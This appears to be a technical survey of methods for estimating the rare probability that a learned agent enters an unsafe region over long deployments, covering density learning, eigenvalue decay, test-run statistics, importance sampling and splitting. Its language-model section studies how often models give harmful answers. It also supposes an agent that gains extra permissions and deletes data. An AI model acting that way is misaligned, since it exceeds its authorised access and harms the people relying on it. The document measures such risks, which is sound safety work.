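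Predicting the logarithm of the density should help in the tail, because a tenfold error then produces the same difference wherever it occurs. But one of their training options, used in a test with three variables, weights each error by the density, which largely cancels this advantage. Their measure of accuracy is the average squared error in the density, divided by the average squared density. If the network's prediction is ten times too high at a point where the true density is a thousandth of its peak, the squared error there is only about 0.00008 of the squared peak, so the average hardly changes. A network can therefore score well on this measure even if its estimate of the probability of being in U is off by a factor of ten.

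That network learns the density for only one starting distribution. Meng and colleagues removed this restriction in 2021. In the Liouville equation, the density at the end of a trajectory is the density at its start multiplied by a factor that depends only on the trajectory. Their network learns that factor together with the future state, so users can change the starting distribution without retraining. Meng and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated trajectories for each of ten systems, which had between 2 and 16 variables. Several of the systems had neural network controllers.

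They report accuracy as Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of the true and estimated densities, weighted by the true density. For the systems with at least seven variables, the divergence was between 30% and 99.87% lower than with kernel density estimation. But this average is also insensitive to the tail. If U has a true probability of 0.1% and an estimated probability of 0.01%, and the estimate is otherwise proportional to the true density inside and outside U, the divergence is just 0.0014, about the same as from shifting a normal curve by a twentieth of its standard deviation.

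One method calculates the probability of a collision by dividing the starting states into cells in which the network is a linear function. For a robot driving around an obstacle, the bounds on this probability fell from 0.042 to 0.0000035 as uncertainty about the robot's starting position and speed was reduced. A worst-case analysis would report only that a collision is possible in each of these cases. However, the bounds don't account for differences between the learned network and the real system, so 0.0000035 is credible only if the network is accurate for very unusual starting states. The tool that finds the cells also failed on six of the ten systems tested.

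In a system without random disturbances, one can avoid the problem of unabsorbed density by adding up the probabilities of all starting cells whose trajectories ever touch U, counting each cell once. *Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States for Safe Autonomous Motion Planning* (Meng, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) instead adds up the probabilities of being inside each obstacle at each time step. This is Boole's sum, which counts a long collision many times and can miss a very short one that falls between time steps.

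The 2022 paper also replaces the cells with sampled states, which makes the method fast enough for a simulated car and hovercraft with about seven to ten variables, including the control inputs. It interpolates the density between the samples, within the smallest convex shape that contains them. If some trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, this shape also covers the obstacle, and the estimate may be too high. The estimate may also be too low, because a finite sample usually leaves out the most extreme states, and these may be the ones that collide.

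When the estimated risk of a planned path exceeds 0.0001, the planner looks for a safer path nearby. Meng and colleagues tested it in 20 random environments for each vehicle and report that it reached the goal more often than the other methods, while more than 99% of its runs were safe. The experiment shows that the estimates are useful for planning, but just over 99% of runs being safe is not evidence that the risk is as low as 0.0001.

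For linear systems, one can calculate an upper bound on the density instead of learning the density itself. If the starting states are uniformly distributed over a box, the density at a later step is at most 1 divided by the volume of the region to which the system has mapped that box. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiply this maximum by the volume of the part of U that the system can reach at that step. The product is an upper bound on the probability of being in U, in the tail as well as in the centre. They use the bounds to choose simple backup controllers that take over when a neural policy might leave the verified states, in systems with more than 800 variables.

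Their program adds up the lower bounds on the probability of being safe at each of M steps, and considers the system verified when the total equals M, which means F(M) is zero. A total slightly below M gives a much weaker guarantee. If it is 999.5 for 1,000 steps, the average probability of being safe at each step is at least 99.95%, but the upper bound on F(1000) is 50%.

### Limits on occupancy

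In reinforcement learning, "density" often means something else. In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) define a state's density as its discounted occupancy. Their program estimates this by adding a kernel for every visited state, weighted by γ^t at step t. They note that this density differs fundamentally from the probability of entering error states, which Geibel and Wysotzki studied in 2005.

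Occupancy is the right quantity for some of their problems. In one test, electric vehicles recharge at 137 stations in Manhattan, and the operators want to limit how many vehicles are at a station. They care about how crowded each station becomes, not whether a vehicle ever visits it. In another test, the algorithm limits how often a motor is very hot. This is reasonable if heat wears the motor out gradually, but not if the motor burns out the first time it exceeds a certain temperature.

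Qin and colleagues also describe safety as the special case in which the entire density lies within the safe region. Zero occupancy of U and zero probability of entering it are then the same requirement, because an agent that spends no time in U never enters it. Chen and colleagues likewise require the density to be zero in the danger set. In *Control Density Function for Robust Safety and Convergence*, Moyalan, Narayanan and Vaidya (2024) construct a density that is zero in the obstacles and derive the robot's controls from it. Their result holds for all starting states except a set of zero volume.

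The equivalence no longer holds once the program allows a small positive density. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues stops when the density in the danger set is below a small tolerance. As with a discounted critic, a late entry adds almost nothing to the density, so an agent that is certain to enter U late in its deployment could still meet a strict limit.

### Newer guarantees and their tail errors

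A guarantee for the tail must bound the largest error in the density, not the average error. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove such a bound for every state and every certified control. They test each control repeatedly, estimate the densities from the observed trajectories, and add controls to the certified set only when the estimates are precise enough. The largest error in the density is at most a constant times η, the uncertainty at which the algorithm stops, and the error in the probability of being safe has a similar bound.

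However, these limits are on absolute error, so the error must be below 0.00003 to distinguish a probability of 0.00003 from zero. For sufficiently smooth systems, the number of controls to test grows at most like 1/η³, and the theorem assumes that the number of runs per control is at least the cube of that. Ignoring constants, η = 0.1 gives 1,000 controls with a billion runs each. The proof requires this much testing, but the method may need much less in practice.

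Their experiment ran for 1,000 iterations, with 200 simulated runs for each estimate of a control's safety. They report only the average squared error in the predicted probability of being safe. This was 0.0023 (a typical error of about five percentage points) when the algorithm could explore without restrictions, and 0.70 when each control had to be at least 90% safe. The average includes many controls the algorithm was not allowed to try, and the estimate falls towards zero for controls far from any tested one, so much of this error probably comes from classifying safe controls as unsafe. The true values came from only 100 runs per control, too few to check a risk well below 1%.

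The trajectories also show whether a run left the safe region at any earlier observation, so one could estimate survival from the same data. Learning the absorbed density would be harder because it has a sharp bend at the edge of U, and the theory assumes a smooth density.

The most recent work replaces the density with a set that contains most of the states. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) trains a neural network to remove artificial noise from simulated states. The network reconstructs unusual states less accurately than typical ones, so the predicted set at each time step contains the states whose reconstruction error is below a threshold. The method chooses the threshold so that, with high confidence, the set misses at most a specified share of the true states. One of the test systems, a simulated chemical reaction, has 8,192 variables,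 far too many for any grid.

If the set for one step doesn't touch U and misses at most 1% of states, the probability of being in U at that step is at most 1%. But a different 1% of runs could be outside the set at each step, so over 100 steps Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 100%. To get a tighter bound for whole runs, one could record each run's largest reconstruction error over all steps and choose a single threshold that at most 1% of runs exceed. If none of the resulting sets touched U, the probability that a run is in U at any of the checked steps would be at most 1%, however many steps there are.

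## The long-run rate at which survival decays

The backward recursion and the forward calculation apply the same transition probabilities at every step. For the three-state agent, each step is a multiplication by Q, the table of moves among the safe states A and B. After enough multiplications, every further step reduces the survival probability by the same factor, whatever state the agent started in. For large t,

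S(t) ≈ c × φ(x) × λ^t,

where x is the starting state. The factor λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q, known as the dominant eigenvalue. It describes the closed-loop system as a whole: among agents that have already survived for a long time, a share λ also survives the next step. The function φ, the dominant eigenfunction, gives the relative safety of each starting state. Its defining property is that its average over the next state, counting it as zero in U, equals λ × φ(x). The constant c depends only on the scale one chooses for φ.

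For the three-state agent, λ is about 0.99709. If φ(A) is 1, then φ(B) is 0.809 and c is 1.0075. An agent that starts in B is therefore about 81% as likely to survive a long deployment as one that starts in A. The formula matches the exact F(100) and F(1000) to three decimal places, but it is inaccurate at very short horizons. For a start in B, it gives an F(1) of 18.7% instead of 5%. The error is multiplied by the other eigenvalue, 0.742, at each step, so it is below 0.05 percentage points by step 20.

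*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes λ and φ as safety measures for robots with learned policies. It illustrates φ with a small grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put or moves elsewhere. Across the grid, φ ranges from 0.286 to 1, so an agent in the worst cell is about 29% as likely to survive over the long run as an agent in the best one.

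Jang and colleagues also explain why the probability of surviving forever can't replace φ. Unless a policy can make the system safe with certainty, that probability is typically zero in every state, so it can't rank the states. For example, the three-state agent eventually enters U from both A and B, but B is the worse place to start. Jang and colleagues direct this criticism at the undiscounted definitions used by Ganai and colleagues and by Huh and Yang.

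### Where the survivors are

Working forwards, the same repetition brings the surviving agents' distribution over states to a fixed one, called the quasi-stationary distribution. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025), the statistician Bartlett introduced the term while studying populations that take a long time to die out. For the three-state agent, the distribution is 96.1% in A and 3.9% in B.

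Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, prove that a process that starts in a quasi-stationary distribution has a constant hazard from the first step. If it starts elsewhere and the survivors settle to that distribution, the hazard converges to the same constant. They connect this convergence with the "mortality plateau" in demography. Demographers found that death rates can level off among the very old, after long assuming that they rise exponentially with age.

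The constant hazard is 1 − λ. Like every hazard, it is an average over the survivors' states:

0.961 × 0.001 + 0.039 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00096 + 0.00194 ≈ 0.0029.

As in the earlier count of entries, B accounts for two thirds of the total. A state's contribution is its share of survivors multiplied by its hazard, so a very rare state can dominate the total if it is dangerous enough. Suppose surviving warehouse robots spend one step in a million in a position from which contact with a person is certain. This position alone adds one in a million to the hazard, as much as the robot's entire hazard in the earlier examples. Engineers who inspect 10,000 random moments from the surviving runs have a 99% chance of missing it.

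Roboticists have measured the effect of such states on walking robots. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, argued that walking is well described as a metastable process, which can continue steadily for a long time before ending in a fall. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, applied this idea to a simulated two-legged robot with a learned policy. They recorded the robot's state each time its left foot landed, then simulated what happened next with no push and with each of four pushes. Whenever the robot landed in a state not close to one already recorded, they added the new state and repeated the simulations from there. This gave them a transition table with 28,757 states, from which they calculated λ and the mean number of steps before a fall, 1/(1 − λ).

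The robot seemed never to fall without pushes. It fell after about 32 steps on average when pushed in 60% of gait cycles, and after about 117 when pushed in 20%. The policy was the same throughout, so λ depends on the environment as well as the policy. Cutting the pushes to a third reduced the hazard by a factor of about 3.7, which suggests that some falls result from several pushes in quick succession. Talele and Byl also found a group of states, reached only after pushes, from which the robot was more than 99% likely to fall at the next step.

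Each state consisted of 13 numbers, so a regular grid would have been too large to use. The method worked because the policy kept the robot in a small part of the state space. When Talele and Byl merged states less readily, the list grew as it would for a space of about four dimensions. But they used only four kinds of push, and a greater variety would probably take the robot to more states.

### Learning the decay rate from transitions

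EigenSafe learns λ and φ without a list of states or a model of the system. Since a policy has to choose between actions, Jang and colleagues use a version of φ that also depends on the action, written ψ(x, u) for action u in state x. The probability of surviving to time t after taking u in x and then following the policy is approximately a constant times ψ(x, u) × λ^t, with the same λ. Averaging ψ over the policy's actions gives φ, up to a constant factor.

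A neural network represents ψ, and λ is a single trainable number. For each recorded transition from x to x′, the training program draws the policy's next action u′ and calculates the squared error

(ψ(x′, u′) − λ × ψ(x, u))²,

with the first term set to 0 if x′ is in U. It adjusts ψ and λ to reduce the average of these errors. The errors would also vanish if ψ were 0 everywhere, so the program adds a penalty when the largest value of ψ in the data differs from 1.

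Jang and colleagues modelled this procedure on power iteration, a standard way to find a dominant eigenvalue. One starts with any positive function, applies the transition probabilities once, divides the result by its largest value, and repeats. The divisors converge to λ and the function converges to φ. For the three-state agent, starting with 1 in both A and B, the calculation goes as follows:

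| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of λ | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9981 | 0.9979 | 0.9971 |
| Estimate of φ(B), with φ(A) = 1 | 0.951 | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.868 | 0.809 |

The method needs no discount, but other eigenvalues and their eigenfunctions reduce the squared error to zero just as the dominant pair does. Jang and colleagues report that training still converged to the dominant pair whatever the starting values. They also prove that every other real eigenfunction is negative in some states, so an optional penalty on negative outputs steers the network away from the wrong solutions.

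Another false solution, ψ = 1 everywhere with λ = 1, is harder to exclude because it fits the data perfectly if they contain no entries into U. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on recorded failures and may have trouble distinguishing safe regions from regions with little data. As with other safety critics, failures to learn from become scarcer as the policy improves.

### The simulation and robot-arm experiments

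To train a safer policy, Jang and colleagues require λ to be at least a target value. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that, from every state and action, the average of ψ at the next step is at least the target times its present value. In the experiments, the target was exactly 1, which only a policy with no long-run hazard can meet. This target keeps pushing the policy to become safer but does not set a tolerated risk. A limit of 1% on F(400), for example, would correspond to a λ of about 0.999975.

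The experiments covered four simulated tasks. One robot had to run with its body below a certain height, and another had to hop with its body above one. A spacecraft had to land within limits on speed, tilt and position, and a four-legged robot had to run without dropping a ball from a plate on its back. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps for the runner and 400 for the others. The comparison methods were SAC, which does not account for safety, the RESPO algorithm of Ganai and colleagues, and EFPPO, which searches over a safety budget instead of weighting violations with a penalty.

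Jang and colleagues plot total reward against the number of steps before the first violation, and report that EigenSafe balanced the two best in all four tasks, though in their introduction they more cautiously call the results comparable to those of modern methods. They attribute the advantage to a more accurate assessment of safety. These comparisons don't test that explanation directly, because they measure how well the policy performs rather than how closely the learned λ matches the observed decay of survival.

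The tests are also short. Each task has 60 episodes, five at each of the last three evaluations for each of four separately trained policies. Even if all 60 came from one policy and none contained a violation, they would show with 95% confidence only that the hazard is below about 0.000125 per step. At that hazard, a violation within a million steps is practically certain.

The second set of experiments used a real UR3 robot arm, which had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. Any spill outside the pan or collision counted as a violation. The state consisted of 776 numbers derived from two cameras and the arm's position. People operated the arm by remote control to collect 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones, with at least 50 of each of four kinds of failure. The policy learned to imitate the demonstrations. At each step, the program drew 50 possible actions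 from the policy, ranked them by ψ, and carried out the one at a chosen rank.

In 20 trials per setting, choosing the tenth-ranked action gave the best results and was safer than both the unfiltered policy and a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. Lower-ranked actions led to more failures, but the top-ranked action also did worse than the tenth. Jang and colleagues attribute this to actions unlike any in the data, for which ψ is unreliable. In one recorded failure of the unfiltered policy, ψ dropped when the gripper took a precarious hold of the bowl, before any almonds fell.

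The experiment supports using ψ to rank actions, although a success rate from 20 trials can have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. It provides little evidence about how well λ works as a forecast. 58% of the training demonstrations failed, so the learned λ describes that mix of successful and failed demonstrations rather than the filtered robot.

### A bound for every horizon

The condition on transitions also yields a certificate. Suppose that some function ψ of the state lies between 0 and 1 and is zero in U, and that from every safe state its average after one step is at least λ times its present value. Applying the condition t times gives

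S(t) ≥ ψ(x) × λ^t

for every t, not just for large ones. For the three-state agent with ψ = φ, this limits F(100) to 25.2% for a start in A. The best barrier function of the earlier kind gave 28.8%, and the true value is 24.7%. The difference is larger for longer deployments. The bound on F(1000) is 94.6%, close to the true 94.5%, whereas the barrier's bound passes 100% at step 347.

The proof requires the condition to hold in every safe state. EigenSafe enforces it only approximately and only on sampled transitions, so its learned function does not provide such a guarantee until someone verifies that the function meets the condition.

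### When the decay only looks settled

The formula with a single λ requires that the agent can reach every safe state from every other one before it enters U. Otherwise, the decay rate can depend on the starting state. Suppose the three-state agent can't return from B to A, and its 0.20 probability of returning is added to its probability of staying in B. An agent that starts in B then survives each step with probability 0.95, while the survival probability from A is eventually multiplied by 0.989 each step. The dominant eigenfunction is 0 in B, so it gives no information about the risk there. *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* notes that such systems may have several quasi-stationary distributions or none.

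The system must also have a spectral gap, meaning that every other eigenvalue is smaller than λ in absolute value. Jang and colleagues give a counterexample with two safe states, where the agent moves from each to the other with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters U. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and the survivors alternate between the two states forever. If the two states had different hazards, the hazard would alternate too. Finally, the system must not change over time, since worn brakes or a busier warehouse would change λ.

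Jang and colleagues consider their conditions mild for real robots because random disturbances eventually take a robot to every part of a connected safe region, though they add that this may take a long time if the disturbances are small. Their theorem requires only that a gap exists, but a forecast also depends on the gap's size. Méléard and Villemonais show this with a randomly fluctuating population that a catastrophe can wipe out at any moment. The distribution of survivors settles at a rate of 0.098 per unit of time. If catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.001, almost all populations still exist when the distribution has nearly settled. At a rate of 0.5, fewer than one in three million do.

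A small gap is especially misleading when an agent has two nearly separate modes of operation. Suppose that the warehouse robot works in a quiet mode with a hazard of 0.1 per million steps and a busy mode with a hazard of 10 per million, and switches from either mode to the other with a probability of one in a million per step. If it starts in the quiet mode, its hazard develops as follows:

| Step | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | Limit |
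|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per million steps | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

During the first thousand steps, the hazard increases too little for any realistic test to detect. Extrapolating from the initial hazard gives an F(1,000,000) of 9.5%, but the true value is 60%. In the long run, only 9% of the survivors are in the busy mode, but they account for 91% of the entries. EigenSafe would also estimate λ incorrectly from data collected entirely in the quiet mode, no matter how much data it had.

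### Extrapolating to a million steps

Even when the decay has settled, a small error in λ grows with the horizon. If the estimate of λ is too high by d, it multiplies the predicted S(H) by roughly e^(Hd). For the warehouse robot, with a true λ of 0.999999 and an F(1,000,000) of 63.2%, the effect is:

| Error in λ | Factor by which S(H) is wrong | Predicted F(H), λ too high | Predicted F(H), λ too low |
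|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 1.01 | 62.8% | 63.6% |
| 0.0000001 | 1.11 | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.000001 | 2.72 | 0% | 86.5% |

A useful forecast for a million steps therefore needs an error well below one in a million. By contrast, a 1% error in c × φ(x) changes S(H) by 1% at any horizon.

Short tests rarely provide this accuracy. Suppose engineers estimate λ as the 400th root of S(400), and their value for S(400) is 1% too high. Their λ is then too high by about 0.000025, which is harmless over a few hundred steps but multiplies the predicted S(1,000,000) by about 70 billion. For F(1,000,000) to be 1%, λ has to be about 1 − 10⁻⁸. This value gets rounded to exactly 1 in the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use, so a program should store the hazard, 1 − λ, instead.

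Errors in different transition probabilities also change λ by very different amounts. In the three-state example, raising A's hazard by 0.001 lowers λ by 0.00097, while raising B's by the same amount lowers it by only 0.00003, because survivors are rarely in B. For errors of equal percentage, B's hazard has the larger effect. Raising it by 10% lowers λ by 0.00016, compared with 0.00010 for A's.

λ can be estimated from many short runs, provided they start in the quasi-stationary distribution. In a simulator, engineers can arrange this by running many copies of the agent and replacing each one that enters U with a duplicate of a randomly chosen survivor. Méléard and Villemonais use this kind of Fleming–Viot particle system to approximate quasi-stationary distributions. Once the distribution of the copies has settled, the share replaced at each step is an estimate of 1 − λ. To measure a hazard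 of one in a million per step to within about 10%, the engineers would still have to observe around 100 entries. That takes about 100 million steps, or nearly four months of continuous driving for a single warehouse robot.

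## Estimating rare entries from a limited number of test runs

The most direct estimate of F(H) is the share of n full-length test runs that enter U. It requires no transition table, critic or eigenvalue. As *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes, estimates from simulated runs don't rely on the Markov property, so they also work for an agent with memory. The runs only have to be independent and match the deployment conditions.

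When F is small, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(nF), where nF is the expected number of entries. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected entries, or ten million runs if F is 10⁻⁵. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an F of 10⁻⁹ requires about 10¹¹ runs. Real policies can already fail rarely enough to make this kind of estimate difficult. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.00036 per run, or one in 2,800, for a learned policy on a Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, 100 failures take about 280,000 runs on average.

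### Test runs without an entry

Even if none of n runs contains an entry, the probability F that a run contains one may be above zero. If F were 3/n, the agent would still complete all n runs without an entry about 5% of the time, since (1 − 3/n)^n is about 0.05. F is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. At that confidence, it takes 300 runs without an entry to show that F is at most 1%, and 300,000 to show that it is at most 0.001%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if there is one entry, 6.3/n if there are two and 17/n if there are ten.

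The rule assumes that the engineers fix n in advance and count every batch of runs. Suppose F is 1%, and they test in batches of 300 runs, making a change after each batch with an entry. If the changes have no effect, each batch has a 5% chance of having no entries, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 20 batches has none.

The length of the runs matters as much as their number. By the same rule, if a million steps pass without an entry, the upper limit on a constant hazard is 0.000003 per step. At that hazard, F for a million-step deployment would be 95%. To lower the limit on F to 1%, the engineers would need 300 million steps without an entry, or nearly a year of continuous driving for one warehouse robot.

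If those steps come from 300 full-length runs, the limit holds no matter how the hazard changes during a run. If they come from 300,000 runs of 1,000 steps, it holds only for a constant hazard, because nobody has tested the agent beyond step 1,000. For the robot with a quiet and a busy mode, the short runs would give an estimate of about 10% for F(1,000,000) instead of 60%. Adding more short runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

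### Fitting a certificate to the same runs

The rule of three applies to an agent that the engineers leave alone. If they also use the test runs to fit something, such as a barrier function that marks out a safe region, the fit makes the record look better than it should. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) allow for this in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. They treat each of N test runs as a scenario that the barrier should satisfy, and permit k violations. If the barrier has d adjustable parameters, the probability that a new run violates the constraint is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

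C(k + d − 1, k) × [the sum over i from 0 to k + d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)] ≤ δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which is the rule of three for δ = 5%. Every extra parameter raises the limit, even if the test contains no violations. With ten parameters and no violations, the limit is about 15.7/N instead of 3/N.

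Prashant and Easwaran applied the method to simulated robots with policies trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used 1,000 runs and a δ of 0.001 to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation per run. For a four-legged robot, the bounds were 0.11 and 0.41. They then trained the policy further, starting from states that tended to lead to regions where the two barriers disagreed, and the bounds narrowed to 0.09 and 0.18. The same retraining narrowed the bounds for a balancing pole from 0.21 and 0.48 to 0.10 and 0.15.

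Even the lower figure is high for repeated use, since an agent with a 9% risk per run is practically certain to violate the constraint at least once in 100 runs. The experiments also rely on a simplified formula, which gives a bound of zero for a one-parameter test with no violations, however few the runs. That can't be right, so the inequality above is safer to use. The guarantee also requires the test runs to be representative of the deployment. Outside a simulator, this may be the hardest assumption to check, although Prashant and Easwaran call it "trivial".

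### Importance sampling

If entries are too rare to observe, engineers can make them more common and correct for the change. Importance sampling does this by altering the probabilities of random events in a simulator, such as sensor faults or gusts of wind. Each run that enters U is given a weight equal to its original probability divided by its altered probability, and each run that stays out of U counts as 0. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of F(H) if the altered system can produce every entry that the original can.

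Suppose the warehouse robot hits someone only if a sensor fails at three particular steps, each with a probability of 1%. F is one in a million. If the simulator raises each probability to 50%, the robot hits someone in one run in eight, and each of those runs gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The average over all runs is one eighth of that, which is again one in a million. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 700 of these runs, compared with 100 million runs of plain simulation.

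Engineers rarely know which three steps matter, so they may have to alter every step, and the weight is a product over all of them. Suppose that the gusts at each step follow a normal distribution, and the simulator shifts it towards U by a tenth of its standard deviation. The average weight over all runs is 1 for any number of steps, but it depends more and more on a few exceptional runs:

| Steps | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
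|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 0.61 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Average squared weight | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At 10,000 steps, nearly every run has a weight close to zero, and the runs with very large weights that should balance them are too rare to appear in any test. The estimate is still correct on average, but it will usually be far too low.

One solution is to alter the disturbances only where doing so helps. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network to choose the distribution of disturbances based on the system's current state. For a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, the network learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller pulls up. The controller can be a black box, but the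 engineers have to know how likely each disturbance is in reality.

Delecki and colleagues tested four systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten estimates per method. The table gives the average size of the error as a share of the true probability. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, alters the disturbances in the same way in every state.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent sampling |
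|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 20 | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 40 | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" probabilities were estimated from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, only about 200 of those runs failed, so the reference value has an error of about 7%. The improvement over plain simulation is still clear. But none of the controllers was a learned policy, and 200 steps is short compared with a deployment.

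The pendulum also shows how importance sampling can mislead. It can fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method produced falls in only one direction. Its ten estimates agreed closely but were on average 54% too low. More generally, Yang and colleagues note that the weights in a sample may be nearly equal, which looks reassuring, even though the sample misses a route into U that accounts for much of the risk.

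Leaving some runs unaltered prevents the largest weights. If the program uses the original system for one run in ten and the weights account for this mixture, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture with bounded weights to obtain a high-confidence bound on a failure probability. The program must choose between the original and altered systems once per run, because choosing again at every step limits the weight only to 10 per step, or 10¹⁰⁰ over 100 steps. The mixture does not make unforeseen kinds of entry more common in the tests.

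Without such precautions, the variance of the estimate can be infinite, for example when a disturbance is normally distributed, U includes all values above some limit, and the altered distribution has less than half the original variance. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) constrain the altered distribution to keep the estimate's variance finite, but they warn that this does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of runs.

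For the Go2 robot, the evaluation can avoid long products of weights by changing only how it chooses the starting state. Each run then has just one weight, but the method can't make a rare disturbance later in the run more common.

### Importance sampling for language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often five language models give a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. They drew answers from altered versions that misbehave more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. These weights are exact because a language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another at random, and anyone with access to the model can calculate the probability of each token.

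Angell and colleagues' estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. But at that probability, 10,000 plain samples contain only about one harmful answer, which is too few to check the estimate closely. The method also depends on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and the experiments covered only single answers.

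To obtain a reference value, Yang and colleagues chose simpler events, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. In each ordinary run, they added up the model's probability of producing the token next, at every position until it appeared. The expected total is F(H), because F(H) is the sum of the probabilities of first entry at each position. For the rarest events on the smaller of their two models, averaging these totals gave a reference value with an estimated error below 1%, even though the token almost never appeared.

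The same method works for any agent whose chance of entering U at the next step can be calculated. For the three-state agent, each run would contribute 0.001 for every step the agent takes from A and 0.05 for every step it takes from B, until it enters U, so even a run without an entry would contribute to the estimate.

To estimate the probabilities without this shortcut, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while staying close to the original. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With only 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these rare events were on average within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion,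 but not 1% from 5%.

The training needs a signal that rewards progress towards the event before the event has ever occurred. For an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any attempt to issue the delete command. If the signal is too narrow, it can leave out whole classes of entries and make the estimate too low. This is worse than making the signal too broad, which wastes samples on harmless runs.

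### Splitting the approach to U into levels

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities unaltered and restarts promising runs instead. Engineers surround U with nested sets, for example all the states in which the warehouse robot is within four, three, two or one metres of a person. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the calculation. If p_1 is the probability of reaching the first set by the deadline, p_2 the probability that a run that has reached the first set also reaches the second, and so on, then

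F(H) = p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4 × p_5,

where the fifth set is U itself. The program saves the complete state of every run that reaches the next set, then starts new runs from the saved states. None of the five probabilities has to be small, even if F(H) is.

Suppose each of the five conditional probabilities is 0.1, so F(H) is 10⁻⁵. In the ideal case, a level with n runs adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n), or 9/n, to the squared relative error. The total for five levels is 45/n, so a relative error of 10% requires n = 4,500. That makes 22,500 runs in total instead of ten million, and the restarted runs are shorter because they begin partway through the deployment.

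The ideal case requires all runs that reach a set to have the same chance of reaching the next. Defining the sets by distance alone does not ensure this, because a fast robot one metre from a person is far more dangerous than a stationary one. Suppose only one in a thousand of the robots that come within a metre is moving fast enough to hit someone. With 4,500 runs per level, about 450 come that close. There is a 64% chance that none of them is fast enough, in which case the estimate of F(H) is zero and restarting the slow ones more often doesn't help.

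The best measure of closeness is F_k(x), the probability of entering U in the remaining steps, which is what the engineers are trying to find. A safety critic approximates this probability and can be useful here even if it is badly calibrated. If the levels are fixed in advance, splitting gives an unbiased estimate for any measure of closeness, so a poor critic only makes the estimate noisier. The measure should account for the time left, since a robot near U is less likely to enter it with one step left than with a thousand. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* derives such measures automatically for models with timers. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), a later work, stresses that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels.

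Adaptive versions set the levels during the test by repeatedly discarding the runs that have made the least progress and replacing them with copies of the others. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) applies this to the pricing of financial derivatives. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes a variant designed for events before a fixed time horizon, whose probability is F(H). The event in that paper is the collapse of a major Atlantic current system.

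Splitting can be used without knowing the probability of any random event, but it requires a system that can restart from a saved state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) specifies that the saved copy must contain everything the simulator needs to continue. For a learned agent, this includes the policy's memory. If neither the policy nor its environment is random after the restart, every copy repeats the same run and splitting doesn't help. Splitting also helps little when entry is sudden, since an agent that can delete a database with a single command may pass through no intermediate sets first.

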